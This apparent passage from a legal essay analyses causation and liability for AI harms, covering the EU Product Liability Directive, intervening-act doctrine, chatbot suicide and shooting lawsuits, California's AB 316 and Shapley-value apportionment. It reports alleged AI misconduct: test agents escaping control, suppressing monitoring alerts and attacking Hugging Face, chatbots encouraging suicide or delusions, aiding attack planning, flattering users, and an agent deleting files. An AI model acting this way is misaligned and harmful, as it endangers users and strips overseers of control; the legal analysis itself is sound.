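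Even in an American civil case, a probability above one half may not be enough if it rests only on statistics. Wright discusses *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case in which a bus allegedly forced a driver into a parked car. The bus probably belonged to the defendant, but the driver had no concrete evidence that it did. The court held this insufficient, and Wright agrees. Courts that accept a doubling of risk as proof in drug or chemical cases are more lenient. Re-runs of a customer's own case are better evidence than the driver had, but loss rates from other customers have much the same weakness as her evidence.

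Statistics are hard to avoid when the alleged defect is a high error rate. Suppose that patients are entitled to a dosing model that gets no more than 1 dose in 10,000 wrong, and the model used gets 4 in 10,000 wrong. An acceptable model would also have made mistakes, so an injured patient has to show that it would not have made this one. If the two models faced comparable cases, the relative risk is 4, and the chance that an acceptable model would have avoided this mistake is at least 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If the model used gets only 1.5 doses in 10,000 wrong, that minimum falls to one third. The patient would then need evidence about their own case, such as a known fault in how the model reads decimal points.

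### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes defects and causation easier to prove. It covers products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products. A model released in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless an update or the model's own continued learning changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

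Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer and is liable even without being at fault. Article 8 extends this liability to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then sells it or puts it into service. This might include a hospital that retrains a model for a new purpose.

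A product is defective under Article 7 if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The existence of a better product does not prove a defect. According to the recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain the European Union's reasons), warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

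Another recital may make claims about chatbots harder to win, because it excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held, under the 1985 directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare a chatbot's wrong answer to that column. The comparison is weak for a dosing model, which is built to calculate a safe dose, but it might persuade a court when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about a home remedy.

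Only individuals can claim. Article 6 covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The customer who lost ten years of family pictures could claim, though perhaps for little money, while a wedding photographer who lost her clients' pictures could not. If the firm restored the family pictures from a backup for free, the customer would have no material loss.

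Articles 9 and 10 make the biggest change for someone injured by an AI system. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present it in an easily understood form. Article 10 allows five presumptions.

| Article | What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
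|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant did not disclose evidence that Article 9 required | Defect |
| 10(2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect |
| 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of such a defect | Causation |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

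In the dose case, the patient could ask for the logs and the results of the developer's safety tests. If the court ordered the developer to disclose them and it refused, the court would presume a defect, but not that the defect caused the injury. The order covers only evidence the developer has, so it may not help if the developer routinely deleted the logs after 30 days. Under the recitals, a product that lacks legally required logging also counts as breaking a safety rule, which fills part of this gap. Once the patient establishes a defect, Article 10(3) helps her with causation, because an overdose is the typical result of a defect in a dosing model.

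Article 10(4) covers cases that are harder to prove. According to the recitals, a claimant should not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, and she only has to argue, not prove, that these difficulties exist. She must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, which is a lower standard than national law usually requires. The directive doesn't define "likely", so courts will have to decide how much lower the standard is.

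These presumptions keep the but-for test but change who loses when nobody knows whether it is met. A developer can rebut any of them under Article 10(5), for instance by re-running the model with the error corrected and showing that the harm would still have followed. That burden is fair because the developer has the model, the settings and the logs, and the patient has none of them.

Under Article 13(1), a developer cannot pay less because someone else also contributed to the harm. If a defect in the model was a cause of the overdose, the nurse's entry and the disabled check do not reduce what the patient can recover from the developer. National law governs whether the developer can later recover part of the money from the hospital. Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Someone at home who asks a chatbot for a dose and takes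 it despite obvious signs that the answer is wrong could therefore lose part of the claim, unlike the hospital patient, who had no such signs to ignore.

One of the defences Article 11 gives manufacturers lets a developer escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The developer's own ignorance is not enough. Countries may exclude this defence in some circumstances, and Finland will continue to do so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert from the international law firm Reed Smith.

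The 27 member states have to make the directive national law by 9 December 2026, and many have been late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. The Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany published its law on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. A directive does not bind private firms by itself, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The national laws may also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although member states are generally not allowed to be more or less strict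 than the directive.

### Does AI need its own causal rules?

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (2023), the legal scholar Daria Kim argues that the existing concepts of causation still work. In Kim's view, AI systems do not inflict harm on their own, because people build, sell and use them, and it is this human conduct that harms the victim through the system. Kim considers it a mistake to describe AI as autonomous and unpredictable, since judges who accept that description may overlook people who could have prevented the harm. Kim agrees that cases are difficult when the relevant conduct is spread over many parties, as it often is.

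Supporters of new rules reply that concepts are of little use to a claimant who cannot prove the facts. Nobody has to know how the model works to show that an output was necessary for an injury, since an investigator can compare what happens with different outputs. The objection is stronger when the patient has to connect the output to something the developer did carelessly, because the model's opacity is a serious obstacle to proving that. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI itself could only suggest that several training changes had combined to cause it. An outsider would have had little chance of proving which change was necessary.

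A long supply chain can defeat a claim even when everyone agrees somebody was at fault. Suppose one firm trained the dosing model, a second adapted it for medicine and a third built it into the hospital's software. One of them carelessly introduced the error, but on the evidence each is equally likely to have done so. Each firm is then only one-third likely to be responsible, and the patient may lose against every one of them. The new directive largely solves this problem for products by making the firm that sold the finished software liable for defective components it built in, so the patient does not have to find out which firm made the mistake.

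It does less for claims that depend on carelessness, such as a claim against the hospital for how it used the model. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022. Under certain conditions, a court would have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

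In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about whether to bring back AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens wanted AI firms to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful model to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

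Neither argument settles the matter. An exploding charger is an easy case because the malfunction is obvious and can hurt someone without a nurse acting on it first. The AI Act is mainly a safety law and does not give injured people a general right to damages. The best case for a new law is narrow. Claimants who have to prove carelessness need some of the help with evidence that the Product Liability Directive gives to claimants who have to prove a defect, but courts don't need a new definition of causation.

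Liability law also leaves a gap before a product reaches the market. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development. A European company that suffered an attack like the one on Hugging Face could not use the Product Liability Directive, because companies cannot claim under it. Even an individual whose private data the agents destroyed might get nothing if the model was unreleased, since Article 11 protects a manufacturer that has neither marketed its product nor put it into service. Either victim would probably have to prove that the developer was careless and that more careful testing would have prevented the attack.

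## Does a later human decision break the causal link?

Unlike the nurse who entered the wrong dose, some chatbot users intend to harm themselves or other people. In those cases, the developer has another defence. It can admit that its model's output was necessary for the harm but argue that the user's decision broke the causal link between them. Lawyers call such a decision an *intervening act*, and a *superseding cause* if it ends the earlier party's liability.

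Suppose the person who asked a chatbot which cleaning products give off a toxic gas had mixed them on purpose to injure the flatmate. The developer could argue as follows.

1. The user freely decided to release the gas.
2. A free decision is a new beginning, so anyone tracing the injury back to its cause should stop there.
3. The chatbot's answer came before that decision. It is therefore mere background, like the shop that sold the products.

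This is a better argument than the plea of insufficiency, because it leaves the user fully responsible.

### Hart and Honoré on voluntary acts

The classic source of the argument is *Causation in the Law* (1959) by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who also proposed the core of the NESS test. They thought courts mostly trace causes as people do in ordinary life. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames to the forest, he caused the forest fire. If the flames are about to die out and a stranger pours petrol on them, the stranger caused the forest fire and the man did not, even though his cigarette was necessary in both cases.

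Hart and Honoré thought that a later human act breaks the causal link only if it is free, deliberate and informed. A person who acts under a threat or during a severe mental illness is not fully free, and a person who relies on false information is not informed. They also held that people can be responsible for someone else's free act without having caused its results. This can happen when they induce the act, for example by advice or persuasion, or when they provide an opportunity for it despite a duty to guard against it. A chatbot that urged the user to gas the flatmate would have used persuasion, which the shop did not. So the developer may still be liable even if the user's decision breaks the causal link.

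The second premise is the most doubtful. The legal philosopher Michael Moore has objected that it seems to exempt human choices from causation. Choices have causes, at least in the but-for sense. The nurse's order history was useful evidence because her decisions depended on what the model suggested. A defender of Hart and Honoré can reply that they were describing how people assign responsibility, not how minds work. The reply is fair, but it turns the premise into a rule about whom to hold responsible, and such a rule can have exceptions.

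### When the later act is the risk itself

Modern law makes a large exception. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* says that if the risk of someone else acting in a certain way is one of the reasons the conduct is careless, that act does not excuse the careless party, even if it is a crime. The *Restatement (Third)* reaches much the same result through the scope test that ruled out the falling hospital ceiling.

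English courts have reasoned similarly. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the door unlocked, and a thief got in. The decorator had to pay for the theft because the reason to lock a door is to keep thieves out. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner of sound mind killed himself in a police cell. The police knew he might do this. The House of Lords held that his decision could not break the causal link, because the police had a duty to prevent exactly that act, but that he shared responsibility for his death.

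The exception also covers words that lead other people to act. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered a prize to the first listener who reached a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find the disc jockey killed another driver by forcing his car off the road. The teenagers chose to speed, but the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because reckless driving was the obvious danger of such a contest.

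The flatmate's injury shows where this approach, which we can call the risk rule, departs from Hart and Honoré.

| How the user came to mix the products | Hart and Honoré | The risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| By mistake, because the chatbot wrongly said they were safe together | The link holds, because the user was misinformed | Liable if the error resulted from carelessness |
| On purpose, after asking an ordinary question about cleaning safely | The link breaks | Probably not liable, because answering the question was not careless |
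| On purpose, after telling the chatbot about the plan | The link breaks, though the developer may still be liable if the chatbot induced the act | Liable if a careful developer would have prevented the answer |
| Under a severe delusion that the chatbot had encouraged | The link probably holds, because the user was not free | Liable if careless design led to the encouragement |

The rules conflict most clearly in the case of the user who announced the plan. The user's decision was completely free, but it was also exactly what a refusal is meant to prevent. The risk rule seems right here, because otherwise nobody could ever be liable for failing to guard against deliberate harm.

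The risk rule has its own difficulty, which is that almost any misuse is foreseeable when a product has hundreds of millions of users. Somebody will use a chatbot's chemistry lesson to hurt someone, just as somebody will use a kitchen knife. The rule does not make every developer liable for every such crime, because it asks first whether the developer was careless. But it moves the dispute instead of ending it. The parties stop arguing about whether the user was free and start arguing about which precautions the developer should have taken. (An early version of New York's RAISE bill on AI safety had a special clause on the "intervening human actor", which the final version lacks.)

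### Suicide and self-harm

American courts long treated suicide as a typical superseding cause. They made exceptions when the defendant's wrong had caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse, and when the defendant had a special duty to keep the person safe, as a jail does. A family that sues a chatbot developer over a suicide has to show that one of these exceptions applies or persuade the court to apply the risk rule.

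Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that his death resulted from his use of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. Sayidali explains in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* that the judge found a duty of care because the companies had allegedly created a foreseeable "zone of risk". It was enough that they should have expected this general kind of harm from a human-like chatbot offered to children, even if they could not have foreseen the exact events that led to Setzer's suicide. Garcia cited the companies' own research as evidence that they should have expected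 such harm.

This ruling did not decide causation. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court had distinguished between foreseeing a general type of danger, which is needed for a duty, and foreseeing the particular injury, which is needed for proximate cause. At that stage of Garcia's case, the judge also had to assume that her allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death or whether his own act broke the causal link.

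The ruling may make causation harder to prove in later cases because the judge treated the app as a product but not the ideas expressed in its conversations. As Sayidali notes, the alleged defects that could count therefore included the lack of age checks and the human-like cues in the design. A family relying on the lack of age checks has to show what would have happened if the app had checked ages, not what would have happened if the chatbot had given a kinder reply on the last night. Their case is strong if an age check would have kept the teenager off the app, but weaker if he would have lied about his age.

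The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to help with a note. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It blamed his misuse of the product and said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

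These separate defences differ in strength. The claim of misuse is closest to the argument that a person's free decision breaks the causal link. It is weak when the user was a child in distress, and weaker still if careful design would have protected such children from themselves. The claim about his earlier suicidal thoughts is a challenge to whether ChatGPT was a necessary cause, since he might have died without it. But a person can have such thoughts for years and survive, so the history alone does not show whether he would have died anyway.

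The 100 referrals to help suggest that OpenAI took some care, which bears on carelessness. They also bear on necessity, because they suggest that one more referral would have made no difference, just as a reminder to check every dose would not have changed what the nurse did. The parents would therefore have a stronger case if they named a different precaution, such as ending the conversation or alerting a parent, and showed that it would probably have worked.

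Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects causation to decide the negligence and wrongful death claims in such cases, and expects the outcomes to depend heavily on the facts. The facts alleged in the newer suits vary a good deal. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, describes Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 after three months of conversations with ChatGPT, as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness, and says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. In two related suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. By contrast, the man in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* already had bipolar disorder, and alleges that the chatbot worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

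A history of mental illness can help either side. It gives the developer the most obvious rival explanation for the act, which makes it harder for a plaintiff to show that the chatbot was a necessary cause. It does not rule out necessity, though, as the poison example in *Burrage* showed. The history also helps the plaintiff show that the act was not free and, if the user described the illness in the chat, that the developer should have foreseen it.

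Tech Justice Law expects its three cases to join the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a group of suits that San Francisco's state court is handling together. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also announced separate but largely identical suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026.

### What the social media verdict adds

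The closest a jury has come to answering this question is in a social media case. On 25 March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who used their services as a child. The jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, even though nobody forced her to open the apps. If a product weakens its users' control over how much they use it, their continued use is hard to treat as a free decision that breaks the causal link, and it is also the risk that makes the design careless.

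The trial judge let the $6 million verdict stand in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Even if the verdict is upheld, it will not settle the chatbot cases, because scrolling for too long is a less drastic act than suicide, and far less drastic than murder.

Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors in the next social media trials should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. If the violence would have caused the same illness without social media, the apps were not a necessary cause. If the illness required both, the violence is another necessary cause and does not clear the companies. Jurors who hear the evidence without this distinction may well treat any second cause as an excuse, as the jury in *Mitchell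 v. Gonzales* apparently treated the boy's inability to swim.

Bloomberg Law's *Causation in Social Media Torts Won’t Flummox Courts* (2026) predicts that causation will be messier to prove here than in the tobacco cases, but still manageable. Smokers who sued often had other illnesses and exposures, and courts were able to handle that. The comparison is only partly encouraging for plaintiffs, because epidemiologists had measured how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and nobody has comparable figures for conversations with a chatbot.

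### Crimes by users

Hart and Honoré's argument is strongest when an adult plans and commits a murder. In April 2025, a gunman opened fire at Florida State University. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026. In September, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the same shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack.

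OpenAI's first argument depends on whether the attack was foreseeable from what the gunman typed. If nothing in the conversations pointed to an attack, answering him was not careless, and the case is like one in which someone asks an ordinary question about cleaning products. The argument fails if he revealed his plan. A court deciding a motion to dismiss normally has to accept the plaintiff's account of what he typed as true.

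A plaintiff can partly avoid the second issue, duty, by choosing which conduct to complain about. American courts are reluctant to require anyone to protect strangers from a third person's crime, but more willing to impose a duty on a party whose own conduct made the crime more likely. A claim that ChatGPT helped plan the shooting concerns something the product did, whereas a claim that OpenAI should have called the police concerns a failure to act. An investigator would have to ask whether the gunman would have carried out the attack without ChatGPT's help for the first claim, and whether the police would have acted on a report in time for the second.

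Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow whose husband died in the attack has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI either. Florida's attorney general filed a separate suit in June 2026 that refers to two shootings. In a statement quoted by Action News Jax, OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged both suspects to seek real-world support, and that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool with hundreds of millions of legitimate users.

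The records in another case may allow a more detailed test of these defences. In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims and relatives sued OpenAI for negligence and for aiding and abetting the attacker, and the province also sued the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked federal courts in December to dismiss the suits. OpenAI argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn about a patient who threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court created that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). OpenAI's argument has some force, because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats.

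OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The figures support its claim to have taken care, but they also help the plaintiffs, because the intentions of a user whose requests trigger 1,800 refusals could have been suspected. Automatic refusals do not prove that any employee knew about the danger, but they raise the question of why nobody looked. The figures also do not cover what ChatGPT wrote when it did not refuse, which is the material that could have been necessary for the attack.

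A claim of aiding and abetting avoids the problem of intervening acts, since nobody can aid a crime unless someone else commits it. But the claimant must normally prove that the helper knew about the wrong, and knowledge is much harder to prove than carelessness, particularly when software wrote the replies.

A user who kills someone does not always act freely. In *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, a suit filed in December 2025, the plaintiffs contend that ChatGPT encouraged a man to kill his mother and then himself. If they could prove that he was severely deluded, the causal link would hold under Hart and Honoré's conditions, even for his mother's death, because those conditions depend on the killer's state of mind rather than on whether the act was a crime.

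### Reliance on advice

People who follow bad medical advice do not intend to be harmed by it. In October 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court over her death earlier that year. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

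The argument that a free decision breaks the causal link gives the developer little help here. Even if the woman freely chose to follow the schedule, her choice was not informed if she believed the schedule was safe. Faulty medical advice is also risky precisely because people may rely on it, as she did. OpenAI could still argue that her reliance was unreasonable, since its terms of use tell people not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. That argument may reduce what the parents recover, but it is unlikely to break the link if the chatbot answered like a doctor, because a developer can easily foresee that people will follow a detailed schedule written for them.

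Necessity is hard to prove here because the parents have to show that their daughter would have survived if ChatGPT had refused or had given competent advice. Reducing such a medicine carries some risk even under a neurologist's care, so a court would need to know how the schedule differed from one that a competent doctor might have written. The missing licence cannot establish necessity. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor. New York's highest court held that the lack of a licence did not by itself show negligence, because it was a lack of skill that could have injured the patient. The case against ChatGPT is too new for a court to have tested any of this.

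Advice can also do harm by persuading someone not to act. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit in which a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He has to prove that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time. Messages in which he proposed seeing a doctor and the chatbot talked him out of it would be much better evidence than his belief now that he would have gone.

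### Can the model itself be the intervening actor?

A developer might also blame a later decision by the model rather than one by a person. Suppose the photo-storage firm's second agent had received a correct summary and deleted the customer's pictures anyway, for reasons nobody can explain. The firm might then argue that the agent acted on its own.

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The statute, known as AB 316, appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). It covers deployers as well as developers, so the hospital in the dose case could not make that plea either. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's labour federation supported the bill, while its Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed it.

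The statute still allows a defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. The California Legislature recorded that late amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

AB 316's effect seems narrow, because Hart and Honoré's argument was about free human decisions and a court had little reason to extend it to software even before the law. An agent that deletes the wrong files is more like a machine that malfunctions or a dog that bites, and owners of either are not cleared merely because it was unpredictable. In practice, it will be hard to separate the defense that AB 316 bars, that the agent did it alone, from one that it still allows, that no careful firm could have foreseen what the agent would do. A firm could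 use much of the same evidence for both, but the second defense exposes it to questions about what it had tested, what it knew, and what it had read about other agents' mistakes.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over the attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face, shows how a state might argue those questions. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state rejects talk of "rogue" AI and alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It claims that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards while testing them, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

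Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Hart and Honoré's account supports him, because the last free human decision before the agents' attack was OpenAI's decision to run the test. A developer can argue that a murderer's free choice breaks the causal link, but it cannot make that argument about the actions of its own agents.

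In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who makes a different argument, that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This argument works against OpenAI on foreseeability, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every lab has identified. It is more useful against a charge of carelessness if OpenAI's precautions were as good as everyone else's, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tugs did not carry them.

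AB 316 may not apply to this case. The statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff is the State of California, not Hugging Face. California alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. It wants penalties, the profits from the allegedly risky practices, and an order that OpenAI change those practices, but not compensation for Hugging Face. For these claims, the continuing danger matters at least as much as the cause of one attack.

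Four advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies a few days earlier under the same law on unfair competition. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs stress that the models acted without human control, because the loss of control is the wrong they allege. A defendant who offered that lack of control as an excuse would be describing the risk that made its conduct careless.

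Treating published research as evidence of foreseeability may lead a lab's lawyers to conclude that it is safer to publish less. Garcia relied on the companies' own studies of human-like chatbots, and Bonta has cited OpenAI's report that its agents suppressed monitoring alerts. Courts can reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by asking what a careful developer would have found out. A developer could still defend itself against a negligence claim, in California as elsewhere, if its model did something that no reasonable test would have revealed.

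## How can responsibility be divided among several necessary causes?

Suppose the injury in the first dose case costs the patient $900,000. The developer's model suggested the dose (M), the nurse entered it (N) and the hospital left its check disabled (C). If any one of these had not happened, the patient would have lost nothing. If we charge each party for the loss that would have been avoided without its contribution, each owes the full $900,000, for a total of $2.7 million.

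The obvious fix is to reduce each bill to $300,000. Necessity alone can't justify unequal shares, because the three conditions have the same effect on the outcome in every combination.

Even the equal split depends on how we count. If one technician switched off the check and another forgot to switch it back on, there are four necessary conditions, and the developer's share falls from a third to a quarter. If we treat the hospital and its nurse as one party, the developer's share rises to a half.

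### Two ways to calculate responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a *degree of responsibility* to the Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote could decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each winning voter could have changed the result alone and has a degree of 1.

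In the first dose case, the injury depends on each of the three conditions, so k is 0 and all three have a degree of 1. In the second dose case, Ana and Ben both entered the model's wrong figure, and either entry would have been enough. The model's suggestion again has a degree of 1. The injury depends on Ana's entry only if we first remove Ben's, and vice versa, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2 for each of them.

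These numbers add up to 3 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they are not shares of a whole. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election, although each of the hundred could fairly say that 99 other people voted the same way.

Chockler and Halpern also consider a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, because the porch would have survived if either load had been absent. They think the person with the larger load may seem more responsible, so they suggest weighting each cause by its size. But the weighted formula still gives every necessary cause a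 degree of 1, whatever its weight, and separates large causes from small ones only when neither was necessary.

The *Shapley value*, introduced by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953, does divide a fixed total. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes it as a party's average contribution over all possible orders. To calculate it, an investigator adds the conditions one at a time and assigns the whole harm to the one that completes a sufficient set, then repeats this for every order and averages each condition's share. The orders are hypothetical, so it doesn't matter that the check had actually been off for a week before the model made its suggestion.

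| First dose case: order | Completed by | Second dose case: order | Completed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, N, C | C | M, A, B | A |
| M, C, N | N | M, B, A | B |
| N, M, C | C | A, M, B | M |
| N, C, M | M | A, B, M | M |
| C, M, N | N | B, M, A | M |
| C, N, M | M | B, A, M | M |

In the first dose case, each condition completes the sufficient set in two of the six orders, so each condition's share is a third, or $300,000. In the second, the suggestion completes a sufficient set in four orders, so its share is 2/3, or $600,000. Each nurse's entry (A or B) does so in one order, so the share for each entry is 1/6, or $150,000.

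Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply this method to wrongdoers who cause a loss together. Let n be the number of parties, and let v(S) be the harm that would have occurred if only the members of group S had acted wrongly. The share of party i is the sum, over every group S that contains i, of

[(n − s)! (s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

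where s is the number of members in S. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which i arrives immediately after all the other members of S. For the suggestion in the second dose case, the groups {M, A} and {M, B} each add 1/6 and the group {M, A, B} adds 1/3, which makes 2/3 again.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- The shares add up to the whole loss.
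- A party that never makes a difference pays nothing. The visitor who sneezed is safe.
- Parties whose acts have the same effect in every combination pay the same.
- Settling two losses together gives the same result as settling them separately.

Ferey and Dehez think the first three are obviously right for the law. They defend the fourth with the example of three firms that pollute a lake and destroy two fish farms. Each firm should owe the same total whether one court hears both claims or two courts each hear one.

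The requirement of equal treatment, together with the requirement that the shares add up to the whole loss, forces a three-way equal split in the first dose case. The developer may have skipped a standard safety test, and the nurse may have followed written instructions exactly, but neither fact changes which combinations of conditions lead to injury. The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility depend only on those combinations, so carelessness affects neither.

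Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which comes somewhat closer to capturing carelessness. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations that a person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

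Suppose the nurse thought that the model's figure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and that the check had a 1 in 100 chance of being switched off. Her degree of blame is then 1 in 100,000. If the hospital had sent an email about the disabled check that she should have read, a court could base the calculation on what she should have known rather than what she believed, and her degree of blame would rise to 1 in 1,000. But the result would be the same whether verifying the dose took five seconds or an hour, which matters a great deal in deciding whether she was careless. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a person.

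### Is causation a matter of degree?

If some causes contribute more to a result than others, causation itself might justify unequal shares. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees defended this idea in 2009. They started from the NESS test and, as Ferey and Dehez note, relied on a *power index*, a type of measure political scientists use for how often a voter can decide an outcome. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman has argued that defendants should pay only in proportion to how much their wrongdoing contributed to the loss.

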